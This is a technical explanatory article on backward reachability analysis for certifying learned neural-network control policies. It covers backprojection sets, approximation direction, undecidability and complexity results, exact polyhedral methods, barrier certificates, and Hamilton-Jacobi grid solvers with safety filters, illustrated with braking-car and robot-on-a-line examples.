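# Backward reachability analysis for certifying learned control policies over many steps

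## What a backward reachability certificate claims

Backward reachability analysis is a method from control theory for proving that a system will stay out of dangerous states. The analyst starts from the states that the system must never enter, such as every position in which a robot touches an obstacle, and works out all the earlier states that lead to them. A system that starts outside all of those states is safe for as many steps as the calculation went back. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) cites reachability work from 1971 and finds that a substantial part of recent research applies the method to neural network controllers.

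A learned policy is a controller, produced by training, that maps the state of a system to an action. Training does not guarantee how the controller will behave in states that the tests missed. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) argues for certifying these controllers before anyone uses them in cars or aircraft, because a network can do well in testing and still react badly to a small change in its input.

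### The closed-loop system and its backward sets

Time runs in steps. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one step, such as the distance to a wall and the speed towards it. The policy π supplies the action π(x), the surroundings add a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, and the dynamics f turn all of this into the next state:

x′ = f(x, π(x), w), where w lies in a given set W.

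The dynamics and the policy together form the closed-loop system, in which the current state and the disturbance determine the next state. A safety question about this system also requires the set I of initial states, the unsafe set A of states that the system must never enter, and the horizon T, the number of steps the answer has to cover.

The one-step backprojection set of A contains the states from which this particular policy may lead into A at the next step. Applying the same definition again and again gives the k-step sets:

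P₀ = A

Pₖ₊₁ = { x : f(x, π(x), w) ∈ Pₖ for some w in W }

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, wrote down this recursion for neural-network policies, leaving out the disturbance to simplify the notation. Pₖ collects the states that can be in A exactly k steps later. The word "exactly" matters. A fast system may enter the unsafe set at step 7 and have left it by step 8, so a single set proves little, and the certificate has to cover the whole sequence:

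Pₖ ∩ I = ∅ for every k from 0 to T.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition as the "avoid" half of its specification. When the condition holds, no initial state leads into A at any step up to T, whatever disturbance from W occurs, but this guarantee does not cover step T + 1.

Checking the sets one at a time is enough because the policy is fixed and only the disturbance is free. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Mitchell proved that when the free input is adversarial, checking the individual sets gives the same result as checking their union over time (a "tube") or running the analysis forward from the initial states. This equivalence fails when the analyst asks whether some input keeps the system safe. An input that avoids A at step 8 may take the system through A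 at step 7, and only the backward tube gives the right answer in that case.

### A car, a wall and three different sets

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s², but its policy slows it at only 2.5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*) metres, so the car needs 10 m under full braking and 20 m under the policy. A collision is therefore unavoidable from anywhere within 10 m of the wall, and this policy leads to one from anywhere within 20 m. From 15 m away, full braking would stop the car with 5 m to spare, but under the policy it hits the wall after 2 seconds at 5 m/s.

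The unavoidable set contains the states from which even the best possible control cannot keep the system out of A. At 10 m/s, it ends 10 m from the wall, while the backprojection set ends at 20 m. Many papers also use the larger backreachable set, which contains every state from which at least one allowed sequence of actions leads into A, whatever the policy does. If the car can brake at any level from none to full, it can coast 40 m in the 4 seconds the policy needs to stop, so the backreachable set over that horizon extends to 40 m.

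Over the same horizon, and with the same disturbances, the sets always nest:

unavoidable set ⊆ backprojection set ⊆ backreachable set.

The policy's action is always one of the allowed actions. So if every allowed action ends in A, the policy's action does too, and if the policy's action ends in A, at least one allowed action does. Repeating this argument at each step extends it to any horizon.

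Only the backprojection set fits the question of whether a given policy is safe. A test against the unavoidable set would pass the start at 15 m, which ends in a crash. A test against the backreachable set never passes a dangerous start, but it would reject a start at 30 m, from which the policy stops the car 10 m short of the wall. A short horizon can also mislead. A certificate with a 1.5-second horizon would correctly include the start at 15 m, because the car has covered only about 12 m by then, but the car hits the wall half a second later.

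The term "backward reachable set" can refer to any of these sets, so readers have to check which one each paper uses. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial on computing such sets from a partial differential equation, use it for the unavoidable set, the states that could lead to a collision despite the best control. A lecture slide by Mitchell (2007) labels that set "uncontrollably unsafe". Everett and colleagues use the term for the backreachable set. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, use it for all inputs that one fixed function maps into a target, which is the backprojection set if the function represents the whole closed loop. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, distinguish minimal and maximal backward reachable sets. The minimal set contains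 the states that cannot avoid the target, and the maximal set contains the states that a controller can steer into it despite the worst disturbance.

### Which way the error has to fall

For a neural-network policy, computing the backprojection set exactly is usually infeasible, so the analyst computes an approximation and has to decide whether it may be too large or too small. In the car example, the true boundary is at 20 m. If the computed set extends to 23 m, a start at 22 m fails the test although the car would have stopped in time. Such false alarms rule out some usable starting positions. If the computed set extends only to 17 m, a start at 18 m passes the test and the car crashes.

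Certifying that a system avoids something therefore requires an over-approximation P̄ₖ, a computed set that contains the true set Pₖ. If P̄ₖ does not intersect I, then neither does Pₖ. But if it does, the overlap may consist entirely of approximation error, so the result is inconclusive and certifying avoidance would require a tighter set.

If the target is a charging pad the vehicle should reach rather than a wall, the analyst wants to show that every initial state leads to the pad. A computed set that is too large would include states from which the vehicle misses the pad, so the proof requires an under-approximation, a computed set contained in the true one, with all of I inside it. Everett and colleagues computed under-approximations for this purpose in 2021. In 2022, Rober and colleagues pointed out that such sets cannot certify safety, since they may leave out states that lead into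 the target, and developed over-approximations for linear and nonlinear dynamics. More recently, Akinwande and colleagues developed separate algorithms for both kinds of set, and Albool and Shoukry compute an inner and an outer set in the same run.

A disturbance adds a further choice. Suppose the policy still commands 2.5 m/s², but depending on the road the car slows at anything between 2 and 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance then lies between 20 and 25 m. A car within 20 m of the wall must hit it, and a car between 20 and 25 m away may hit it. Akinwande and colleagues define both versions through the set next(x, k) of all states that are possible k steps after x:

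may reach A: next(x, k) ∩ A ≠ ∅

must reach a goal set G: next(x, k) ⊆ G

Arrival needs the must-reach version, while avoidance needs the may-reach version, which is why the recursion above has "for some w" in it. Their backward condition for arrival is demanding because a single must-reach set has to contain all the initial states, so every trajectory has to be in the goal at the same step. Their forward condition allows trajectories from different initial states to arrive at different steps.

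The same distinction between "some" and "all" applies when an analyst replaces the network with simpler upper and lower bounds on its output, a step called relaxation. For each state, the bounds give a range of possible actions. Rober and colleagues obtain an over-approximation by collecting the states for which some action in the range leads into the target, and an under-approximation by collecting those for which every action does. This in effect treats uncertainty about the network's exact output as an additional disturbance.

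### Why neural networks are hard to run backward

In classical control, a change of variables is often enough to turn a forward analysis into a backward one. This fails for neural networks because their activation functions and weight matrices may not be invertible. A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An output of zero could have come from any z ≤ 0, and Everett and colleagues warn that sets carried backward through such functions soon become infinitely large. Weight matrices cause similar trouble when they map many inputs to the same output. A matrix that turns two numbers into one does this to whole lines of inputs, and even a square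 matrix can do it if it is singular.

The points that satisfy a linear inequality such as 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a half-space. An intersection of finitely many half-spaces is a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron, such as a triangle or a box, is a polytope. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints, and solvers handle such problems quickly.

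Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. One layer computes −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 from two inputs. The inputs that give a result between 2 and 3 are those for which −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and they form an infinitely long band in the plane. Next, put a ReLU in front of this layer and look for the points that it sends into the band:

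- Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and the points of the band itself qualify.
- Where only x₂ is positive, the ReLU sets x₁ to zero, so every point with x₂ up to 3.125 qualifies, however negative x₁ is.
- Where only x₁ is positive, no point qualifies.
- Where neither is positive, the output is the origin. The origin lies in the band, so the entire quadrant qualifies.

In this example, the preimage of an interval of length one under one weight matrix and one pair of ReLUs consists of three unbounded pieces, and their union is not convex. Each piece is a polyhedron, so linear programming can find the exact set. However, Forets and Schilling note that for k layers of n ReLU neurons the number of pieces can grow like 2 to the power kn, which is about a million for two layers of ten neurons. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025)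 treats the exact set as intractable for this kind of reason and computes approximations from inside or outside.

Many methods for closed loops avoid inverting the network. Rober and colleagues first ignore the network and use only the limits on actions and states to bound the backreachable set, which is guaranteed to contain the backprojection set. Within that bounded region, they describe the policy with constraints that run forward, from state to action. A solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states whose successors lie in the target. These values define a box that contains the backprojection set.

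### Assumptions and strength

A certificate is a theorem about a model. Mitchell notes in passing that safety analysis checks whether the mathematical model of a system can enter the unsafe set. How far the theorem applies to the physical system depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail in the car example.

The analyst has to know the system's dynamics. For linear systems, Rober and colleagues assume that the system matrices are known. If rain halves the car's braking to 1.25 m/s², the policy needs 40 m to stop, so a car that starts 25 m from the wall hits it, even though that start passed on the dry-road model. Manganaris and colleagues consider the need for highly accurate models a fundamental limit of set-propagation methods, and report that most successful demonstrations have been on small simulated systems.

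The policy and the analyst also have to know the state. The backward analysis in Everett and colleagues assumes perfect observation, although their forward analysis allows for sensor noise. If a range finder shows 22 m when the wall is 19 m away, the car appears to be on the wrong side of the 20 m boundary. Disturbances also have to stay within W. Everett and colleagues need only the smallest and largest values each forward disturbance can take, not their probabilities, but a gust outside that range voids the proof.

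The certificate also depends on how a person defines the unsafe set, which is easy to get wrong. If the state records the distance from the centre of the car and nobody adds the 2 m from there to the front bumper, the certificate permits collisions. The certificate also covers only the states at each time step. At 10 m/s with a 0.1-second step, the car moves a metre between steps, so it can pass through a thin pole undetected unless the analyst makes the pole thicker in the unsafe set. Methods that confine the search to a bounded operating region, such as that of Rober and colleagues, further assume that the region contains every state the system could have come from.

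Even where the assumptions hold, published results differ in how much they prove. An exact result gives the true backward set of the model. An enclosing result gives a set that provably contains the true one, which is enough for a safety certificate but can cause false alarms. A statistical result limits, with a stated confidence, how often failures occur among states drawn at random from a stated distribution. For example, if 1,000 independent random starts produce no crash, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of starts drawn in the same way lead to one, but this does not establish whether any particular start is safe. An empirical result reports what happened in the trials without giving a bound. Akinwande and colleagues describe testing on a finite set of scenarios as common in industry because it scales, but unable to give a formal guarantee.

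A paper can contain more than one of these kinds of claim. Albool and Shoukry compute enclosing sets for a network that models both the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and its controller. Their bounds are rigorous for the network, but the network's agreement with the simulator is an empirical finding. If the simulated robot crashed from a certified start, the theorem about the network would still hold, and the crash would show that the network did not match the simulator.

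## What theory says can be decided, and at what cost

A certificate with horizon T covers only the first T steps. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that it is undecidable whether a system under a given policy ever enters the unsafe set, at any step. Any algorithm that tries to answer this question for all policies will therefore give a wrong answer or never finish on some systems.

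### A policy that runs a computer program

The proof builds a ReLU policy that executes a program for a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose two counters hold whole numbers of any size. Each numbered line of the program adds one to a counter, subtracts one from a counter unless it is already zero, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it eventually stops. Schilling and Zimmermann take this result from Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook.

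The state of the control system consists of three numbers (ℓ, c₀, c₁): the current line and the two counters. For whole numbers, the expression

sⱼ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(ℓ − j) − ReLU(j − ℓ))

equals 1 when ℓ = j and 0 otherwise, so a few ReLUs can act as a switch for line j. If line j adds one to the first counter, its part of the network outputs ℓ + sⱼ and c₀ + sⱼ. For a subtraction the new counter is ReLU(c₀ − sⱼ). The parts for all lines run side by side, and every part except the current one just copies the state. The output layer adds everything up and subtracts the surplus copies. The dynamics do nothing except pass the network's output on as the next state. If the system starts at (0, 0, 0) and the unsafe set contains the states at the "stop" line, the system becomes unsafe exactly when the program stops.

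This construction needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state, although the layers get wider as the program gets longer. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs may grow too. The difficulty therefore arises even with simple physics, no disturbances and a known starting point. Similar constructions for recurrent networks date from the 1990s.

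The question can remain undecidable even when every quantity is bounded, as in a physical system, because the digits of a number between 0 and 1 can store a program's memory just as the counters do. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) cites an older proof that the question is undecidable even for continuous piecewise affine maps of a square into itself. A piecewise affine map applies a linear map plus a constant, which may differ from region to region, and ReLU networks compute maps of this kind. If the system instead rounds its bounded state to a fixed number of digits at every step, only finitely many states remain and the question becomes decidable. The same paper proves that this version is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

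For ReLU policies with linear dynamics, searching horizons 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a path into the unsafe set if one exists. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this for a broader class that includes dynamics switching between finitely many linear modes. However, no method can confirm safety for every safe system in that class. So if a computer can list and check certificates of some type one by one, some safe systems in the class have no certificate of that type. Otherwise, running the certificate search alongside the search for an unsafe path would decide safety for every system in the class, which is impossible.

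A fixed horizon of T steps avoids this undecidability. In the construction above, running the program for T instructions shows whether it stops within that limit. The analyst cannot simply run the system from a whole set of initial states, but over T steps the policy's ReLUs have only finitely many on/off combinations.

### The price of a finite horizon

Analysing even one pass through a network can take a lot of computation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. This means that a computer can check a proposed "yes" quickly, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and nobody has such an algorithm.

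Their argument translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and the network evaluates a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This gives 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. The puzzle with n clauses has a solution if these values can sum to n.

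The original proof has a flaw because network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. *Reluplex* adds a check meant to keep them near 0 or 1, but x = ½ passes it and satisfies both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", which no truth value can. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½ would leave only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

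Their repair shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLUs are on and which are off. To check a "yes" answer, they guess this pattern and then solve a linear program. The whole problem therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Katz and colleagues tested 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations. For one property, their solver finished 41 of the networks after about 1.5 million case splits and 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four. The tests covered a single pass through each network, without a feedback loop.

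### Exact sets, piece by piece

Fixing the on/off pattern also makes exact backprojection possible. Suppose the dynamics are linear, x′ = Mx + Bπ(x) + c. For a given pattern s, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the policy reduces to an affine map π(x) = Kₛx + dₛ. The pattern occurs in a region Rₛ that linear inequalities describe. If the target is a polytope {y : Hy ≤ h}, the states in Rₛ that lead into it are those with

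H(M + BKₛ)x ≤ h − H(Bdₛ + c).

These are again linear inequalities in x, and deriving them requires no matrix inversion. Within a bounded operating region, each pattern contributes at most one polytope, so the one-step backprojection set is a finite union of polytopes. Each polytope becomes a target for the next step back, and the union stays finite over any fixed horizon. If a disturbance w from a polytope W is added to the next state, the analyst treats w as an extra variable and projects it out, which again leaves polytopes. A finite-horizon certificate for a ReLU policy with linear dynamics can therefore be exact, without false alarms.

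The number of pieces limits the method. A policy with 10 ReLUs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns per step, and over five steps 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Most of them never occur if the state has few dimensions. With one hidden layer and a two-dimensional state, each ReLU switches along a line, and ten lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 1,024 patterns are impossible. In ten dimensions, all 1,024 can occur.

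By the same argument, five steps produce at most 56⁵ (about 551 million) pieces, because within each piece the next step's switching boundaries are again at most ten lines. Real counts tend to be much lower. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, give Nⁿ as a better approximation than 2ᴺ for N ReLUs and n input dimensions, which would be 50² = 2,500 here. They trained a network with 40 ReLUs to imitate a two-dimensional oscillator and found 248 regions. Chaining ten copies to cover ten steps gave 33,946 regions, or 137 times as many for ten times the ReLUs. This is not far from the hundredfold growth that N² implies.

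This pattern is an observation and has exceptions. The map 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length, so the number of pieces doubles at every step. After 50 steps it has 2⁵⁰ pieces in one dimension, while the rule of thumb predicts 100. Bazille and colleagues proved that reachability within a given number of steps is NP-complete for continuous piecewise affine maps with just two state variables. A small state therefore helps in many cases, but it does not guarantee that analysis over several steps will be tractable.

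### Marching from region to region

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, reachable polyhedral marching, lists the regions that occur without trying all 2ᴺ patterns:

1. It runs the network on one starting point and records which ReLUs are on.
2. It writes down the inequalities that define the region with this pattern and uses linear programs to remove the redundant ones. Each remaining inequality is a face that the region shares with a neighbour.
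3. For each face, it finds the neighbour's pattern. Only ReLUs whose switching boundary coincides with that face can change.
4. It repeats this for every new region until none are left.

All regions connect through shared faces, so the search finds every one. To compute a backward set, the algorithm intersects each region with the states that the region's affine map sends into the target. An earlier version of *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) computed backward sets of a learned pendulum model over 50 steps.

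Marching can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region, whereas earlier exact methods worked through the network layer by layer and had no usable result until the end. On two aircraft-collision networks that violated a safety property, marching found a violation in 0.01 seconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the fastest exact alternative. On two networks that satisfied the property, it took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the alternative. Certifying a network requires the complete search, so stopping early mainly helps to find errors.

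Backward search can be faster when the closed-loop system has a continuous inverse. A network of ReLUs may have one even though a single ReLU has no inverse, and Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find this in several trained systems. The backward set of a connected target is then also connected, so the search can ignore regions that are not adjacent to those it has already found. For the ten-step oscillator, this cut the number of regions from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to 1 minute.

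Exact analysis can be slow even with two state variables. A closed-loop model of a taxiing aircraft had 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours. In both examples, a trained network also replaces the physical dynamics, so the sets are exact only for that network. Hybrid zonotopes, a set format with on/off variables, store a union of sets without listing every piece.

### When finitely many steps cover all time

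Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but many individual systems do have a proof for all time. Write pre(S) for the one-step backprojection set of S, so that Pₖ₊₁ = pre(Pₖ). Suppose the analyst finds a set U that contains the unsafe set A and satisfies

pre(U) ⊆ U.

Then every backprojection set Pₖ lies inside U, by induction on k. The base case is P₀ = A ⊆ U. If Pₖ ⊆ U, then Pₖ₊₁ = pre(Pₖ) ⊆ pre(U) ⊆ U, because enlarging a target never shrinks its backprojection.

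A system outside U also stays outside. If a state x outside U had a possible successor in U, x would belong to pre(U) and therefore to U, a contradiction. So if no initial state lies in U, the system is safe at every future step.

A computed set Q that contains pre(U) can be used in place of pre(U) itself. If Q lies inside U, so does pre(U). If Q extends outside U, the test is inconclusive. When the analysis is confined to an operating region, U must include everything outside that region unless the system provably stays in it, because the system could otherwise leave and return somewhere unsafe.

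Rober and colleagues prove a version of this test. In the simplest case, U is the unsafe set. This choice was enough to end the calculation for a simulated quadrotor after one step instead of six. More often, U is the union of the enclosures P̄₀ to P̄ₘ, and the analyst checks whether P̄ₘ₊₁ lies inside it. This is valid if every enclosure contains the backprojection of the whole enclosure before it. Some tighter methods use the constraints of several steps at once. Their enclosures contain the true sets Pₖ but may not meet this condition. For those methods, Rober and colleagues' version still works if the new enclosure lies inside an earlier exact set.

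The exact calculation can run forever on a safe system. Take a robot on a line with the unsafe set x ≤ 0, dynamics x′ = x + π(x) and the policy π(x) = x − 1, which two ReLUs can compute. The next position is 2x − 1, so the robot doubles its distance from the point x = 1 at every step. The backprojection sets are x ≤ ½, then x ≤ ¾, then x ≤ ⅞, and in general

Pₖ = { x : x ≤ 1 − 2⁻ᵏ }.

Each set is larger than the last, so their union never passes the test, even though every start at x ≥ 1 is safe. The larger set U = { x : x ≤ 1.1 } passes immediately because its backprojection is x ≤ 1.05. Overestimating the backprojection by 0.01 gives x ≤ 1.06, which still passes. However, the certificate rejects the safe starts between 1 and 1.1.

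Exact iteration sometimes reaches a set that no longer changes. For a learned pendulum model with limited torque, Vincent and Schwager computed the states from which some choice of torques keeps the pendulum within its limits forever. In the terms used here, these states form the complement of an unavoidable set. The computed set stopped changing after 61 steps and 10 hours, and it had three separate parts made up of 958 polyhedra.

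### Searching for the set directly

A barrier certificate is a function B whose sign separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and which the system can never carry from one sign to the other:

B(x) > 0 for every x in A

B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ 0 for every w in W.

The set U where B is positive passes the stopping test because, by the last condition, no state outside U has a successor inside it. Conversely, if U passes the test and contains no initial state, setting B to 1 on U and −1 elsewhere gives a barrier certificate. Both methods therefore search for the same kind of set. Backward analysis builds it up from A, while a barrier search fixes a family of functions, such as polynomials of a given degree, and looks for suitable coefficients.

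For the robot on the line, the family B(x) = b − x is enough to settle the question, which infinitely many exact backward steps do not. The condition on A requires b > 0, and the last condition requires 2b − 1 ≥ b, so any b ≥ 1 works as long as no initial state lies below b.

But the family has to contain a suitable function, and the search has to find it. Akinwande and colleagues say such certificates are often hard to compute in practice. Vincent and Schwager say the same of Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every trajectory and prove that a system settles down. They cite very small piecewise affine systems that are known to be stable, but for which several methods fail to find a Lyapunov function. For the taxiing aircraft, they estimate that one of these methods would need a linear program with about 400,000 variables.

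An analyst learns little about the system from a failed barrier search. If an exact backward set overlaps the initial states I, however, the analyst can identify a starting state that can lead to a crash and the step at which the crash happens. Backward sets do not depend on I, so the analyst can reuse them when the initial states change. But backward analysis requires computation for every step and may never pass the stopping test.

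A barrier of this form also requires safety at all future steps, which some tasks don't need. Suppose a drone lands after 60 steps but would hit a mast at step 80 if it kept flying. A backward certificate with T = 60 can cover the whole flight, but no barrier certificate exists unless the model includes the landing.

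## Numerical solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid

The exact polytopes of the previous section require linear dynamics and a ReLU policy. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works for nonlinear dynamics and for unsafe sets of any shape. It represents the backward set with a function of state and time that solves a differential equation. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the solution gives the exact backward set. In practice, a computer approximates the solution on a grid of states.

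### From a distance to a differential equation

Time now runs continuously from 0 to T, and disturbances are left out for now. The closed-loop system follows ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x. A function l describes the unsafe set A by being zero or negative inside A and positive elsewhere. Usually l is the distance to the boundary of A, with a minus sign inside A.

Let V(x,t) be the lowest value of l along the system's trajectory from time t to time T, given that it is in state x at time t. A trajectory that starts at x at time 0 enters A within the horizon if and only if V(x,0) ≤ 0.

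To find an equation for V, split the remaining time into a short interval of length h and everything after it. The lowest l still to come occurs in one part or the other:

V(x,t) = min{ lowest l between t and t + h, V(x(t+h), t+h) }.

This is the principle of dynamic programming. For small h, the lowest l during the interval is close to l(x). Over the same interval, V changes by about h(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where the gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable. Subtracting V(x,t) from both sides leaves

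0 = min{ l − V, h(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f) }.

A minimum of two numbers is zero when one of them is zero and the other is not negative, so dividing the right-hand entry by h changes nothing. With H = ∇V·f, which is called the Hamiltonian, the result is

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x).

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses the equation in this form. If the system has yet to make its closest approach to A, V stays constant along the trajectory and ∂V/∂t + H = 0. If the system is now at its closest point to A, V = l.

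The robot on a line from the previous section has a continuous-time counterpart, ẋ = x − 1, with x ≤ 0 unsafe and l(x) = x. Left of x = 1 the robot drifts towards the hazard, and right of it the robot moves away. The solution is

V(x,t) = 1 − (1 − x)e^(T−t) for x < 1

V(x,t) = x for x ≥ 1.

Over a horizon of three seconds, V(x,0) ≤ 0 for every start up to 1 − e⁻³, or about 0.950.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

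At x = 1 the slope of this V jumps from e^(T−t) to 1, so the gradient in the equation is undefined there. Mitchell and colleagues note that such kinks can develop even when the dynamics and l are smooth.

Requiring the equation to hold only away from kinks would allow wrong solutions. For example, suppose |V′| = 1 between 0 and 1, with V = 0 at both ends. The distance to the nearer end satisfies this equation everywhere except at the kink in the middle. But any zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that starts and ends at zero also satisfies it away from its kinks, including one that touches zero at the midpoint, where the true distance is ½.

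Adding a small multiple ε of V's second derivatives to the equation rounds off the kinks in its solution, and the viscosity solution is the limit of these smoothed solutions as ε shrinks to zero. *Reachable set for Hamilton-Jacobi equations with non-smooth Hamiltonian and scalar conservation laws* (2022) recalls that this procedure yields a unique solution when, as here, the problem fixes the values at the final time.

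Mitchell and colleagues proved that the states where the viscosity solution is zero or negative are exactly the backward set. The theorem assumes that f is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the state changes f by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A ReLU policy satisfies the Lipschitz condition if f is also Lipschitz in the action, but a policy that jumps from "turn left" to "turn right" violates it.

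### The game between control and disturbance

Mitchell and colleagues proved their theorem for a game in which one player chooses the control u to keep the system out of A and an opponent chooses the disturbance w to push it in. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = max over u of min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w),

and the states with V ≤ 0 form the unavoidable set. In this game the disturbance may depend on the control input at the same instant, which gives the opponent a slight advantage. Mitchell and colleagues accepted this because it can only make the unavoidable set larger. The disturbance can also stand for an unknown parameter such as a vehicle's mass. However, the calculation then lets the mass jump from moment to moment, which is too pessimistic for a quantity that is unknown but constant.

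They write the equation as ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0. Without the zero, the solution would miss trajectories that had entered A and already left it, as a single backprojection set does. To include these trajectories, their proof lets the opponent slow or freeze the system by multiplying f by any factor between 0 and 1. Choosing the factor that lowers V most turns H into min{0, H}. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024) state in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* that this equation has the same solution as the one derived above.

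### Putting the learned policy into the equation

To test a particular policy, the analyst replaces u by π(x):

H = min over w of ∇V·f(x, π(x), w).

The equation no longer includes a maximization over the control. Its solution, Vπ, is zero or negative at the states from which this policy may lead into A within the horizon. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses this form, without a disturbance, for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway.

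A grid solver needs the policy's action only at the grid points, so the analyst can treat a network of any size as a black box, without inverting it. Chakraborty and Bansal rendered a camera image for each point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid and ran the controller on each image. But the calculation includes no information about the controller's actions between grid points, which on their grid are 1.5 m apart along the runway.

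Most software solves the best-control version by default. Its solution, V⁺, relates to the policy's value by

Vπ ≤ V⁺,

because π is one of the control strategies over which the game maximizes. For the braking car 15 m from the wall, V⁺ is 5 m while Vπ is −5 m. So V⁺ ≤ 0 shows that no policy can guarantee safety from a state, but V⁺ > 0 does not certify a learned policy.

### Safety filters

The best-control solution can still protect a system if the engineer allows it to overrule the policy. A safety filter passes on the policy's action while V⁺ is above a small margin m. Otherwise it applies the control that maximizes the worst-case rate of change of V⁺:

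πF(x) = π(x) if V⁺(x) > m

πF(x) = the u that maximizes min over w of ∇V⁺·f(x, u, w) if V⁺(x) ≤ m.

Bansal and colleagues describe a filter of this type that interferes with a learning algorithm only when the system is near the unavoidable set or when new observations reduce confidence in the model. With this filter, a quadrotor learned by trial and error in flight without crashing and retreated safely from a strong disturbance.

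The guarantee depends on running the backward calculation until V⁺ stops changing. Then ∂V⁺/∂t = 0 and the equation gives H ≥ 0, which means that at every state some control keeps V⁺ from falling, whatever the disturbance. If the calculation covers only three seconds, H can still be negative, and a filter that reuses that solution at every step can let the system enter the unavoidable set.

The theorem certifies the filtered system. Its proof does not use the policy π, so it would be the same for a policy that acts at random. The theorem does not show how the network would behave without the filter, or whether the filtered system would ever finish its task.

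The filter also needs a model with few enough state variables to solve on a grid. The safety analysis treated the quadrotor as a point mass. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recommend such filters for self-driving cars, humanoid robots and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Their solver handles at most four state variables, far fewer than a humanoid has, so a humanoid's filter based on this solver would have to use a much simpler model. They also argue that a V⁺ computed before the mission goes out of date when the wind or the obstacles change. Their solver is fast enough to recompute it while the robot is moving.

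### The calculation and its cost

Akinwande and colleagues note that grid methods suit backward analysis naturally, since the calculation starts from the values at the final time. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over a bounded region of states and set V = l at every point.
2. Estimate ∇V at each point from the neighbouring values. The usual fifth-order scheme, called WENO, gives the most weight to the neighbours among which V is smoothest, to avoid averaging across a kink.
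3. Compute H at each point, with a little extra smoothing that keeps the calculation stable. For a fixed policy, the solver can look up f(x, π(x)) in a table.
4. Step back in time by Δt. The step must be short enough that the system cannot cross a whole grid cell. Weekly and Bayen allow three quarters of a cell.
5. Keep the smaller of the old and new values at each point, so that V never rises as the calculation moves backward.
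6. Repeat from item 2 until time 0, then interpolate between the points to find where V = 0.

With 100 points per dimension and 8 bytes per value, one copy of V takes 8 MB for three state variables, 0.8 GB for four, 80 GB for five and 8 TB for six. Storing the sets for M horizons requires M copies, as *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running Cost Function* (2021) points out.

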